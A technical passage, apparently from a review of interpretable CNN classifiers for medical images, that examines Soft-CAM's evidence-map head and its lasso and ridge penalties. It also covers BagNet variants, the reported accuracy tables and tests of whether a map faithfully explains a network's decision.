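Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art classification and strong localisation, using only labels for whole slides or scans. They measure classification with the area under the curve and localisation with the Dice score, which compares a highlighted area with an expert's outline. A high Dice score would show that the map tends to highlight the tumour, but not that a bright cell's score came from the tissue beneath it.

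*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) removes all weights from the head. Its FA-CNN assigns a fixed group of channels to each class, such as six channels per class for 100 classes. Averaging a class's channels gives its map, and averaging the map gives its score. The network divides each score by the sum of all scores, so scores of 3 and 1 become probabilities of 75% and 25%. Adding the same map to every class would change these probabilities but leave softmax probabilities unchanged, so this method avoids the ambiguity of softmax.

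To keep a channel's meaning stable through the network, layer $L$ mixes the previous features with a bounded update $F$:

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\right)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\right)$$

By layer 20, the update has a weight of only 5%. A builder can therefore watch a class's map form gradually across layers. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps respond to the grass, but this response fades after the ninth layer.

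On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FA-CNN reached 81.78% accuracy. ResNet-18 reached 77.74% with the same simple training and 83.44% with its standard training. On CIFAR-100, FA-CNN reached 77.03% and the best ResNet reached 78.10%.

Farvardin and Chapman tested the maps by removing growing shares of pixels and measuring the network's accuracy, but did not compare the maps with marked objects. Two slower methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image did better when up to 20% of the pixels were removed. The paper describes removing the most important pixels but treats high accuracy afterwards as a success, which makes sense only if they removed the least important ones. The map cannot contain negative evidence because the ReLU removes it.

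FA-CNN's alignment applies to channels, not positions. If each of its 24 layers contains at least one 3×3 convolution, with pooling after every eight layers, the receptive field is more than 100 pixels wide. The network shows which class a feature belongs to, but not which pixels produced it.

### Matching the backbone to the target

The best receptive field is roughly the smallest one in which an expert could still recognise the sign. A microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a retinal blood vessel) fits in a 33-pixel patch, but an enlarged heart does not fit in a 64-pixel one. Where the right size is unclear, a builder can train the same design with several field sizes, as Wienholt and colleagues did with their patches, and choose the smallest one with acceptable accuracy. The builder should also check each class separately, because Wienholt and colleagues' average area under the curve stayed between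 0.900 and 0.911 across patch sizes despite the large loss on pneumonia.

The receptive field is also measured in pixels of the resized image, so shrinking a photograph before classification makes each cell cover more anatomy. Shrinking may erase small lesions too.

| Backbone | Stride (pixels) | Region behind each cell (pixels) | Accuracy cost against an ordinary network | Suitable targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
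| ResNet-50 | 32 | 427×427 | None if the weights are copied | Large lesions and signs that need context |
| VGG-16 with a 1×1 head | 32 | 212×212 | None in Soft-CAM's tests, after retraining | Medium-sized lesions |
| BagNet-33 | 8 | 33×33 | None on retinopathy grades; 3.7 points on macular degeneration | Small lesions, if a cluttered map is acceptable |
| Sparse BagNet | 8 | 33×33 | 0.8 to 1.4 points on retinopathy, with severe grades missed | Small, scattered lesions in early disease |
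| BagNet-33 with attention | 8 | At least 105×105 | None on retinopathy grades; 1.4 points on macular degeneration | Small lesions whose meaning depends on their surroundings |
| Separate patches (MedicalPatchNet) | 64 | 64×64 | 0.001 to 0.009 in average area under the curve; much more on pneumonia | Local findings on chest X-rays, and shortcuts such as tubes or lettering |

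## Training the network and penalising the map

A converted ResNet can keep its old weights, but a converted VGG-16 needs retraining, and so does any network if the builder wants to penalise its map. Soft-CAM is the most complete published example of retraining in both cases. Apart from the penalty, it uses the usual recipe for fine-tuning an image classifier.

### The recipe and the data

Djoumessi and Berens started with Torchvision's ResNet-50 and VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced the heads and trained all the layers together for 70 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 16. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve to 0.0001. They used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update into the next, and a weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks the weights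 slightly at every step. To vary the training images, they flipped, rotated, cropped and shifted them at random, and changed the colours of the retinal photographs.

Djoumessi and colleagues had trained Sparse BagNet almost identically, with 100 epochs and batches of 8. They took the settings from an earlier systematic comparison for grading retinopathy with ResNet-50, so these settings are a starting point for other kinds of images.

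Soft-CAM's three datasets supply five tasks, because the two retinal datasets each have a two-class and a multi-class version.

| Dataset and task | Images | Classes | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, grade 0 against 1–4, or all five grades | 45,923 from 28,984 people | Grades 0 to 4: 73%, 15%, 8%, 3%, 1% | 75% training, 10% validation, 15% test |
| Retinal OCT, two classes | 34,962 | 26,346 normal, 8,616 with drusen | 80% training, 20% validation, separate test set |
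| Retinal OCT, four classes | 17,200 | 45% normal, 34% abnormal vessel growth, 10% diabetic swelling, 9% drusen | 80% training, 20% validation, separate test set |
| Chest X-rays, normal against pneumonia | 14,863 | 60% and 40% | 75% training, 10% validation, 15% test |

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sections of the retina, and drusen are deposits beneath it. The OCT test set has 250 images per class. All images of one patient are in the same part of the split, so a network can't raise its score by recognising a patient from training.

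Djoumessi and Berens left out the X-rays that show something abnormal other than signs of pneumonia, about half of the 30,227 images in the full collection. This made the task easier, because the network never had to tell pneumonia from another disease and a map of anything unusual would have been enough. Accuracy would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

### The loss

Training minimises a loss, which for one image of class $y$ is

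$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j,c} |A_c(i,j)| + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j,c} A_c(i,j)^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. It is 0.22 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 80% and 0.01 if it gives 99%. The second term is the lasso penalty and the third is the ridge penalty. Both sum over every cell of every class's map, including those of the wrong classes. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their strength. Together, the two penalties form the elastic net penalty.

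Soft-CAM prints the ridge term without the square, as $\lambda_2\sum\|A_c^{ij}\|_2$. Each entry is a single number, whose norm is its absolute value, so the printed term is a second lasso penalty. Djoumessi and Berens must mean the squared norm, the standard definition given by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (2010). Their results support this reading, because ridge and lasso changed the maps in opposite directions. Anyone reusing Soft-CAM's $\lambda_2$ should check the code, since some definitions also halve the squared term.

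Friedman and colleagues' lasso penalises a model's weights, which are the same for every image, so it removes a feature for all images. Soft-CAM penalises the evidence layer's output, so it can push different cells towards zero in each image. It can't adjust the cells independently, though, because they all share one set of weights. Gradient descent rarely produces exact zeros, so a "sparse" map usually has many cells close to zero, and its sparsity is better measured by counting the cells within a small threshold of zero.

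### What each penalty does to a map

Lasso pulls every cell's score towards zero with the same force, $\lambda_1$, however small the score. Ridge pulls with force $2\lambda_2 A_c(i,j)$, which is strong for large scores and nearly zero for small ones.

Suppose a 16×16 map has to produce a logit of 1, so its cells must add up to 256. A single cell could hold 256 with the rest at zero, or every cell could hold 1. The lasso penalty is $256\lambda_1$ in both cases. The ridge penalty is $65{,}536\lambda_2$ for the single cell and $256\lambda_2$ for the even map, so it strongly favours spreading the evidence.

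Lasso does not favour concentrated evidence in this way. It penalises positive and negative scores that cancel out. If the positive cells add up to 356 and the negative ones to −100, the logit is still 1 but the penalty rises to $456\lambda_1$. Lasso also suppresses cells that reduce the cross-entropy by less than they add to the penalty, which is why the background of a lasso map looks clean. In Sparse BagNet, the penalty raised the share of non-zero scores that were negative on healthy images from 92.2% to 99.1%, and the share that were positive on diseased images from 14.5% to 37.4%. Most non-zero scores on diseased images were still negative, which is expected because most of a diseased retina is healthy tissue.

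Friedman and colleagues point out that lasso, when applied to weights, tends to pick one of several near-identical features and ignore the others. This is less likely when the penalty applies to the cells of a map, because the same weights score every cell. If an opacity covers 30 cells with similar features, all 30 get similar scores.

### How the penalties divide evidence between classes

Softmax fixes only the difference between two classes' maps, and a penalty can settle how that difference is divided. Suppose the disease map must exceed the healthy map by $d$ at some cell. If the disease score is $a$, the healthy score is $a-d$, and the ridge cost is proportional to

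$$a^2 + (a-d)^2$$

The derivative of the ridge penalty $a^2 + (a-d)^2$ is $2a + 2(a-d)$, which is zero only at $a = d/2$. Ridge therefore sets the disease map to $d/2$ and the healthy map to $-d/2$, for a penalty of $d^2/2$. Putting the whole difference into one map doubles the penalty.

The lasso penalty is $|a| + |a-d|$, which equals $|d|$ for every $a$ between 0 and $d$, so the pairs $(d, 0)$, $(d/2, -d/2)$ and $(0, -d)$ all have the same penalty. Lasso rules out large shifts shared by both maps, but still allows either map to be blank.

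The 2×2 example has a difference map of 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5. Ridge would turn the disease map into 1.75, 3.75, −1.75, −0.75 and the healthy map into its mirror image. Lasso would leave the original maps unchanged, because their absolute values add up to 16, the minimum for this difference. The total would also be 16 for a blank disease map and a healthy map of −3.5, −7.5, 3.5, 1.5.

Displaying the difference map is therefore still safer with two classes and lasso. Adding a small ridge penalty would break the tie, and Friedman and colleagues recommend a mixture close to pure lasso for a similar reason. Soft-CAM's weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, also favours the even split, but only weakly.

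With more classes, minimising the ridge penalty, which squares the scores, subtracts the mean of all classes' scores at each cell. Minimising the lasso penalty, which uses their absolute values, subtracts the median. If grade 3 scores 4 more than each of the other four grades at some cell, the lasso penalty is smallest when the scores for grades 0 to 4 are 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, and the ridge penalty is smallest when they are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 3.2, −0.8. A linear evidence layer can subtract the mean exactly but can usually only approximate the median. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens saw the expected pattern in their network with attention. For a photograph of severe retinopathy, the lasso version had almost no positive scores on the maps of the other grades, while the version without a penalty had both positive and negative scores on them.

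### Choosing the strength

The penalties sum the map's entries, so the same coefficient has more effect on a larger map. A two-class map has 512 entries with a ResNet and about 7,200 with BagNet-33, which rises to about 18,000 with five classes. Averaging the entries would make coefficients easier to transfer between maps of different sizes. The code's treatment of a batch is also worth checking, because averaging the cross-entropy over 16 images while summing the penalty over them makes the penalty 16 times stronger than the formula implies.

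A useful way to compare lasso settings is by how much the penalty grows when one logit rises by 1. With average pooling over $N$ cells, the sum of that logit's map must rise by $N$, which adds $N\lambda_1$ to the penalty if the cells are positive.

| Network and task | $\lambda_1$ | Cells | Price of one unit of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retinal photographs, two classes | 5×10⁻⁵ | 256 | 0.013 |
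| VGG-16, retinal photographs, two classes | 10⁻⁶ | 256 | 0.0003 |
| ResNet-50, OCT, four classes | 9×10⁻⁴ | 256 | 0.23 |
| Sparse BagNet, retinal photographs, two classes | 5×10⁻⁵ | about 3,600 | 0.18 |
| Sparse BagNet, retinal photographs, five grades | 6×10⁻⁶ | about 3,600 | 0.02 |

ResNet-50 and Sparse BagNet have the same coefficient on the two-class retinal tasks, but the penalty is 14 times as expensive for Sparse BagNet.

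The penalty also limits the network's confidence. A small rise in the correct class's logit lowers the cross-entropy by $1-p_y$ per unit, so adding evidence stops reducing the total loss once $1-p_y$ falls to $N\lambda_1$. If a network could set its map freely, its confidence would settle at about 99% for ResNet-50 on retinal photographs, 82% for the two-class Sparse BagNet and 77% for ResNet-50 on OCT. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. It is worth checking whether a penalised network's probabilities match how often it is right, because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

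The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the search over $\lambda_1$. With two equally common classes, an empty map gives a probability of 50%, so changing the logit by one unit reduces the classification loss by at most 0.5. The empty map therefore has the lowest total loss whenever $\lambda_1$ is above $0.5/N$, which is about 0.002 for 256 cells and 0.00014 for 3,600. Friedman and colleagues start from the equivalent limit for their models and work down to a thousandth of it in about 100 equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but someone training a deep network can probably try fewer than ten.

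Djoumessi and Berens chose the highest $\lambda_1$ that did not noticeably reduce accuracy or area under the curve on the validation set. For two-class retinal photographs, this was 5×10⁻⁵ for ResNet-50 and 10⁻⁶ for VGG-16. They don't explain the fiftyfold difference, but it shows that a coefficient may not transfer between backbones even when the maps are the same size.

"Noticeably" leaves a lot to judgement. In the Sparse BagNet paper, Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that a device manufacturer could first set clinical performance thresholds, then use the strongest penalty at which the model still meets them. For a graded disease, those thresholds should include a minimum sensitivity for each grade.

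### Classification results

Each table cell gives accuracy, then the area under the curve for two-class tasks or Cohen's kappa for the others. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the quadratic version used here penalises large grading errors more than small ones. It suits retinopathy grades, but accuracy is better than kappa for the four OCT classes because they have no natural order.

| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with evidence layer | ResNet-50 with evidence layer and lasso | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with evidence layer | VGG-16 with evidence layer and lasso |
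|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, two classes | 0.899 / 0.923 | 0.899 / 0.926 | 0.895 / 0.923 | 0.907 / 0.938 | 0.915 / 0.942 | 0.911 / 0.938 |
| Retina, five grades | 0.850 / 0.800 | 0.851 / 0.811 | 0.851 / 0.801 | 0.863 / 0.835 | 0.861 / 0.834 | 0.859 / 0.827 |
| OCT, two classes | 0.994 / 0.999 | 0.994 / 1.0 | 0.996 / 1.0 | 0.994 / 1.0 | 0.994 / 1.0 | 0.988 / 0.999 |
| OCT, four classes | 0.970 / 0.963 | 0.974 / 0.960 | 0.963 / 0.955 | 0.967 / 0.955 | 0.963 / 0.947 | 0.947 / 0.929 |
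| Chest X-ray | 0.953 / 0.988 | 0.942 / 0.983 | 0.941 / 0.979 | 0.952 / 0.989 | 0.957 / 0.999 | 0.953 / 0.990 |

The networks in the first two columns of results compute the same function and should be equally accurate, so comparing them can't show whether the new head preserves accuracy, but it does give a rough measure of noise. On chest X-rays, two training runs of the same model differed by 1.1 percentage points, so smaller differences elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that one model is better.

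VGG-16 is a real test of the conversion because its new head computes a different function. Without a penalty, its accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, within the noise. The area under the curve of 0.999 on chest X-rays may be a misprint, because with such an almost perfect ranking, a well-placed threshold should give an error rate far below 4.3%.

With the lasso penalty, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on four of the five tasks compared with the unpenalised network, for both backbones. On the four-class OCT task, it fell from 0.974 to 0.963 with ResNet-50 and from 0.963 to 0.947 with VGG-16. For VGG-16, that means 53 errors per 1,000 test images instead of 37. Djoumessi and Berens (2026) claim in *SoftCAM*, the published version of the paper, that the method "maintains classification performance". That is fair for most of the table, but an increase of over 40%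 in errors deserves a mention. Repeating each run with several random starts would show how much of that increase is due to the penalty.

### The trade-off on chest X-rays

Radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, so Djoumessi and Berens could measure how well the maps matched them. They first set negative scores to zero. Activation precision is the share of the remaining total that lies inside the boxes. Activation sensitivity is the sum of the scores inside the boxes divided by the boxes' area:

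$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_B}{T}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{T_B}{|B|}$$

Here $T$ is the total of all scores on the map, $T_B$ is the total inside the boxes and $|B|$ is the number of positions the boxes cover. In the 2×2 example, the disease map with negative scores set to zero is 2.5, 5.5, 0, 0. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.45, 1, 0, 0. If a box covers the two right-hand cells, precision is 1/1.45 = 0.69 and sensitivity is (1+0)/2 = 0.5.

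Doubling every score leaves precision unchanged but doubles sensitivity. Sensitivity is therefore meaningful only if all the maps have the same scale, which the formula does not specify. When the maps are scaled from zero to one, sensitivity is the average brightness inside the box, so one very bright cell can lower it by making the rest of the box dim in comparison.

| Map | ResNet-50 precision | ResNet-50 sensitivity | VGG-16 precision | VGG-16 sensitivity |
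|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence map, lasso | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| Evidence map, no penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| Evidence map, ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.412 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.470 | 0.318 | 0.403 | 0.303 |

Lasso gave the highest precision, and the ridge maps filled more of the box, as expected from the penalty calculation above. The ridge coefficients were 7×10⁻⁵ for ResNet-50 and 2×10⁻⁴ for VGG-16, and accuracy was about 0.95 with both. Djoumessi and Berens recommend combining the penalties to suit the task, but they use only one at a time in their experiments.

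On ResNet-50, the unpenalised evidence map and Grad-CAM have almost identical scores, as expected, since they are equivalent on this network. The whole gain in precision over Grad-CAM, from 0.525 to 0.654, therefore comes from the penalty. A builder could get the same gain without replacing the classification head, by training an ordinary ResNet-50 with a lasso penalty on its class activation map.

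ScoreCAM, applied to the ordinary ResNet-50, also scored slightly higher than the ridge map on both measures. Djoumessi and Berens write that all their variants generally outperformed the post-hoc methods on precision and sensitivity, but ridge on ResNet-50 outperformed only some of them. The results favour the new head more clearly on VGG-16, where its evidence map beat Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM on both measures even without a penalty. This fits with the errors these methods make on heads with several layers.

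The numbers can't be compared between papers. In TTE-CAM, Djoumessi and Berens used the same X-ray collection as in Soft-CAM and a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy, but they report an activation precision of 0.12 for CAM and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. Soft-CAM reports four times that score for Grad-CAM, so the two papers must have processed the maps differently. To compare two models, an assessor should run both through the same code.

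### How training goes wrong

If the penalty is far too strong, the maps become almost empty and the network gives every image nearly the same probabilities. On the two-class retinal photographs, this would produce an accuracy of 73%, the share of healthy images, and a cross-entropy of about 0.58, the lowest a constant prediction can reach. Partial collapse, in which one class's map is near zero on every image while the others work normally, is harder to notice. Builders should therefore record the highest raw score on each class's map during training, using validation images of that class. The heat maps alone may not reveal the problem, because most software rescales each map to its own maximum, which makes faint noise look like strong evidence.

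The bias can also dominate the decision. Friedman and colleagues leave the equivalent term, the intercept, out of their penalty. If a builder does the same with an evidence layer, the bias becomes the only way to change a logit without a penalty. A bias that is 1.0 higher for "healthy" than for "diseased" gives every retina a 73% probability of being healthy, without any evidence from the image. Soft-CAM's formula includes the bias in the map and so penalises it like real evidence, but the bias can still appear as a faint tint over the whole image.

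Some reliance on the bias is reasonable, because a retina is healthy when it has no lesions, which may leave the map with nothing to highlight. But a missed lesion produces the same empty map. A builder can check how much the bias matters by subtracting it from the logits and counting how many predictions change, separately for healthy and diseased images.

A strong lasso penalty can make a network miss lesions while its overall accuracy stays high. On referable retinopathy, the penalty lowered Sparse BagNet's sensitivity by 2.9 points but raised its specificity (the share of healthy or mildly affected eyes it classified correctly) from 99.1% to 100%. Part of this change is a shift towards predicting "healthy", which a lower decision threshold could reverse. But the area under the curve also fell, which means the network became worse at ranking the images, and changing the threshold cannot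 fix that.

With all five grades, Sparse BagNet's complete failure on grade 3 barely affected its accuracy, because the grade is so rare. Kappa showed the problem more clearly, falling from 0.830 to 0.780. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens also found that stronger lasso penalties often caused their networks to miss late stages, which they attribute to the small number of training examples. This is plausible because a feature that identifies grade 3 reduces the cross-entropy mainly on the few images of that grade, while the lasso penalises any score it produces on the other 97%. They report that adding attention reduced the problem. Giving rare grades more weight in the cross-entropy is simpler and worth trying first, along with a weaker penalty.

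## Testing whether the map explains the decision

A network's accuracy does not measure how well its map explains its decisions, so a builder has to test the map separately. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort, because a bug it catches would invalidate the results of the others.

### Recomputing the logits from the saved map

The builder saves each class's raw map at its original resolution, averages its cells in a separate script, and compares each average with that class's logit from the deployed model. The two should agree to within rounding error. A model with another pooling rule needs that rule instead of the average.

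An ordinary ResNet-50 with a CAM script also passes this check once the script adds the bias. To confirm that the network computes its decision from the map, the builder can add 256 to one cell of a 16×16 map just before the averaging and check that the logit rises by exactly 1. Editing CAM's map in the ordinary network doesn't change the logit, because the network doesn't use that map to compute it.

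Passing the test proves that the map determines the score, but it doesn't show which pixels determined the map. Even an untrained network with random weights passes. Suppose a backbone moved the features of every lesion 150 pixels to the left, which ResNet-50's wide receptive field would allow. Every map would point to the wrong place, but its cells would still average to the logit.

### Hiding the top-ranked regions

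The deletion test measures how the network's confidence changes when the image regions that the map scores highest are hidden. In Soft-CAM's version, Djoumessi and Berens enlarge the map to the size of the image, divide it into non-overlapping patches of 33×33 pixels and rank the patches by their mean score. They hide the patches one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until $k$ are hidden. After hiding each patch, they run the network again and record its confidence in the class it originally predicted. A 512×512-pixel image holds 225 whole patches, so $k=15$ hides about 6% of the image and $k=30$ about 12%.

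Dividing each confidence by the original one gives the deletion curve. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.72, 0.45 and 0.27 as three patches are removed one by one, the curve runs 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3. The area under it, divided by the three steps, is 0.65. A smaller area means confidence fell faster, which Djoumessi and Berens interpret as a sign of a more faithful map.

The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. A black square on a retinal image may look like a haemorrhage, and a grey one may be unlike anything the network was trained on. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods. The ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the hidden pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels or another fill.

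They prove that this happens even in a linear model, where the score is a sum of pixel values $x_i$ times weights $w_i$. Setting a pixel to zero removes $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking is by weight times value. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score in proportion to $w_i$ alone, so the best ranking is by weight. Both rankings are valid, but each fill favours a different family of methods.

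An ideal fill would remove the information in a patch and still leave a natural-looking image. None of the existing fills Picard and colleagues tested did both. Many images made up entirely of fill still received a confident class label. A builder can check a fill by running an image made entirely of it through the network. If the evidence map contains strong scores, the fill is adding evidence of its own.

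It is also hard to compare networks by hiding patches. Suppose two networks produce the same map, except that the first network's scores are all twice as large. Hiding a patch lowers the first network's lead for "disease" from 6 to 2 and the second's from 3 to 1. The first network's confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.881, or 88% of its original value, and the second's falls from 0.953 to 0.731, or 77%. The larger drop makes the second map look more faithful, although both maps rank the patches identically. For the same reason, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) rejects this kind of test for comparing models.

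Their alternative is to hide one patch at a time and record how far the logit falls. They then rank the patches by this fall and by the map's total in each patch, and correlate the two rankings. In the 2×2 example from earlier, the disease map is 2.5, 5.5, −1.5, −0.5. If hiding each cell's patch produced falls of 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and −0.5 (negative values are rises), the rankings would differ only in the order of the last two patches, and the rank correlation would be 0.8. Doubling all the logits would not change the correlation, because it depends only on the order of the patches.

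Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune each network on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that hidden patches become familiar. Hiding the most damaging patches cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9% before this step and from 76.9% to 54.0% after it. Part of the original drop therefore probably came from the images looking strange, though fine-tuning may also have taught the network to rely on several regions at once.

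This benchmark included two intrinsically explainable networks, and both had more accurate maps than the standard networks. One of them was BagNet-33, whose cells each depend on a small patch of the image, so the result is independent support for local evidence maps. However, the test uses the fine-tuned network rather than the deployed one, and hiding single patches can miss cases where two regions matter only together.

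The deletion curve can still be used to test the deployed network, but it needs a control that hides the same number of randomly chosen patches. If hiding random patches lowers confidence just as much, the map's ranking is no better than a random one. The test is also worth repeating with at least two fills for the hidden patches. Results for healthy and diseased images are best reported separately, because hiding a few patches of a healthy retina leaves plenty of healthy tissue, so even a perfect map may produce a flat curve.

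### Comparing the map with experts' annotations

Top-k localisation precision measures how many of the map's strongest patches contain something an expert has marked. With $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-ranked patches, it is

$$\text{precision}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in T_k} \mathbb{1}[\text{patch } p \text{ overlaps an annotation}]$$

If three of the top five patches touch a marked lesion, the precision is 0.6. A patch counts even if it shares only one pixel with the annotation, so large annotations make high scores easy. A random map would score well on an X-ray with a box over most of one lung. Small lesions limit the maximum score. If drusen occupy only eight patches, even a perfect map can't exceed 8/15 = 0.53 at $k=15$.

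Precision also doesn't penalise missed lesions. A builder should report the share of marked lesions that the top patches touch as well.

The annotations may be incomplete. In the Sparse BagNet study, Djoumessi and colleagues asked the clinician to re-examine the highlighted patches that contained no marked lesion. She concluded that almost all of them probably contained a lesion missed the first time. This is encouraging, but a clinician who knows that a model flagged a patch may look harder for a lesion. The test would be fairer if it included unflagged patches without revealing which were which.

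High precision shows that the map matches where experts locate the disease, but not that the network used those places to make its decision. A program that traced every lesion would score perfectly without any connection to the classifier.

### Checking the sign of the evidence

Activation consistency measures whether evidence is positive in diseased images and negative in healthy ones. Soft-CAM calculates the share of positions with positive scores in each diseased image and the share with negative scores in each healthy image, then averages each share over the test set.

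For the penalised ResNet-50, the positive share in diseased images was 0.55 on retinal photographs, 0.23 on OCT scans and 0.79 on chest X-rays. The negative share in healthy images was 0.76, 0.83 and 0.45, in the same order. Djoumessi and Berens treat higher values as better, but a diseased scan with one small lesion should have few positive positions. The 0.23 on OCT may well be right, since drusen fill only a small part of the scan.

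The low figure for healthy X-rays is harder to explain. The network classified 94% of the test images correctly, yet on average the evidence was not negative over more than half of a healthy X-ray. One possible cause is that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so the individual maps can all shift by the same amount without changing the prediction. With two classes, a builder should therefore count signs on the difference map, where zero favours neither class.

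With average pooling, the difference map of a correctly classified diseased image must have a positive mean, so correct classification guarantees at least one positive cell. Strong positive cells in healthy images would be a more useful finding, because they show what could cause a false alarm if the image contained slightly more of it.

The score also depends on whether zeros are counted. Sparse BagNet's version divides by the number of non-zero positions, while Soft-CAM's divides by all positions. A map with three positive cells, one negative cell and 252 zeros would score 0.75 by the first rule and 0.01 by the second.

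### Changing pixels outside a cell's apparent region

With ResNet-50, a cell's score may depend on pixels far outside the tile the cell covers on screen. To find out where the evidence lies, the builder picks a bright cell near the middle of the image and replaces everything outside a small window around it with pixels from a healthy image. The builder records the cell's raw score, then widens the window and repeats, for example with widths of 33, 65, 129, 257 and 427 pixels. The last window contains the cell's whole receptive field, so the score must return to its original value. Each window should be centred on the tile's top-left corner, which is the centre of the receptive field in ResNet-50.

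Suppose the cell scores 30 in the original image. If it still scores 28 with a 65-pixel window, the evidence is local. If it scores 4 with that window and reaches 28 only at 257 pixels, the tile on screen is misleading about where the evidence is.

The score could still drop for either of two reasons. It may have depended on a lesion outside the tile, or on surroundings that help identify a lesion inside it. To distinguish these, the builder can instead replace the tile and keep its surroundings. If the score stays high, the evidence was outside the tile.

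In BagNet-33, pixels outside a 33-pixel patch cannot affect that patch's score, so if replacing them changes the score, the code has an error. With attention added, outside pixels can affect the score, and the test measures how much they do. Unnatural images can distort the result, as in the deletion test, because the edge of the window may look like a lesion. Repeating the test with several healthy images as replacements shows how much the result depends on which image is used.

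Neither Soft-CAM nor TTE-CAM includes this test, which addresses the question that recomputing the logits leaves open. The test matters because, in the masked-VGG experiment described earlier, a blank region of the map still influenced the output.

### Soft-CAM against five post-hoc methods

Djoumessi and Berens compared their maps with those from five post-hoc methods applied to the ordinary networks. Besides Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, they used LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately by its positive gradient. The other two methods trace the class score back to individual pixels. Guided Backpropagation passes back only positive gradients through positive activations, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

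Radiologists had drawn boxes on the X-rays, and experts had marked lesions on 65 retinal photographs and 40 OCT scans. The table gives the ResNet-50 results for $k=15$. Higher localisation scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Map | Localisation: retina | Localisation: OCT | Localisation: X-ray | Deletion: retina | Deletion: OCT | Deletion: X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
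| LayerCAM | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Soft-CAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Soft-CAM, lasso | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

With the lasso penalty, Soft-CAM localised best on all three datasets. Its deletion score was far better than Guided Backpropagation's on OCT scans but worse on retinal photographs, where the two Soft-CAM maps ranked last.

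The OCT deletion result is the strongest evidence for the method. At $k=30$, the area for the penalised map fell to 0.31. If the areas are averages over the steps, relative confidence averaged only about 0.05 between the sixteenth and thirtieth patches. In a two-class network, that means the network had switched firmly to the other class rather than just become less confident. The experiment lacks a control that deletes random patches and tests the same network. This control matters because the paper does not specify the fill for deleted patches, and the fill might push this network towards one class.

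Differences in confidence could matter more in the four-class OCT task. The area at $k=30$ was 0.609 for the penalised ResNet and 0.825 for the unpenalised one. By the calculation in the training section, the ResNet's penalty would hold its confidence to about 77%. VGG-16's penalty was 300 times weaker, and its area improved only from 0.826 to 0.806. Some of the ResNet's improvement may therefore reflect lower confidence rather than a better ranking of patches.

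On retinal photographs, the poor deletion scores suggest that hiding the pixels beneath the highest cells is a poor way to remove the evidence behind them. The scores don't show that the evidence maps are unfaithful in the head, because the cells still average to the logit. One reason that hiding these pixels works poorly is ResNet-50's wide receptive field. Another may be that its padding shifts the displayed map by about 16 pixels, which is half the width of a patch and enough to miss a small lesion. Guided Backpropagation works at pixel level and avoids this offset. A builder could test whether the offset matters by shifting the map back before ranking the patches.

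The X-ray deletion scores hardly differ between methods. Hiding 6% of an X-ray left average relative confidence between 0.95 and 0.98, whichever map was used to choose the patches. Pneumonia can cover much of a lung, so the test needs to hide more of the image to be informative.

VGG-16 is the better test of the new head because Grad-CAM and the evidence map are not equivalent there. On retinal photographs, the penalised map and Grad-CAM both scored 0.65 for localisation, and the unpenalised map scored 0.54. Deletion scores were 0.78 for the penalised map, 0.73 for the unpenalised map and 0.72 for Guided Backpropagation. On OCT, the penalised map and Guided Backpropagation were nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.65.

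The deletion test scores only partly support Djoumessi and Berens' conclusion that Soft-CAM was also superior on the two multi-class tasks. For VGG-16 on the five retinopathy grades, LayerCAM had the lowest area, at 0.869, against 0.882 for the penalised evidence map and 0.905 for the unpenalised one.

In their deletion comparisons, Djoumessi and Berens used different trained networks, testing the post-hoc maps on the ordinary network and each evidence map on its own converted network. It would be fairer to apply every method to the same converted network. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM should then match the evidence map, so the informative comparisons would be with the pixel-level methods and random patches.

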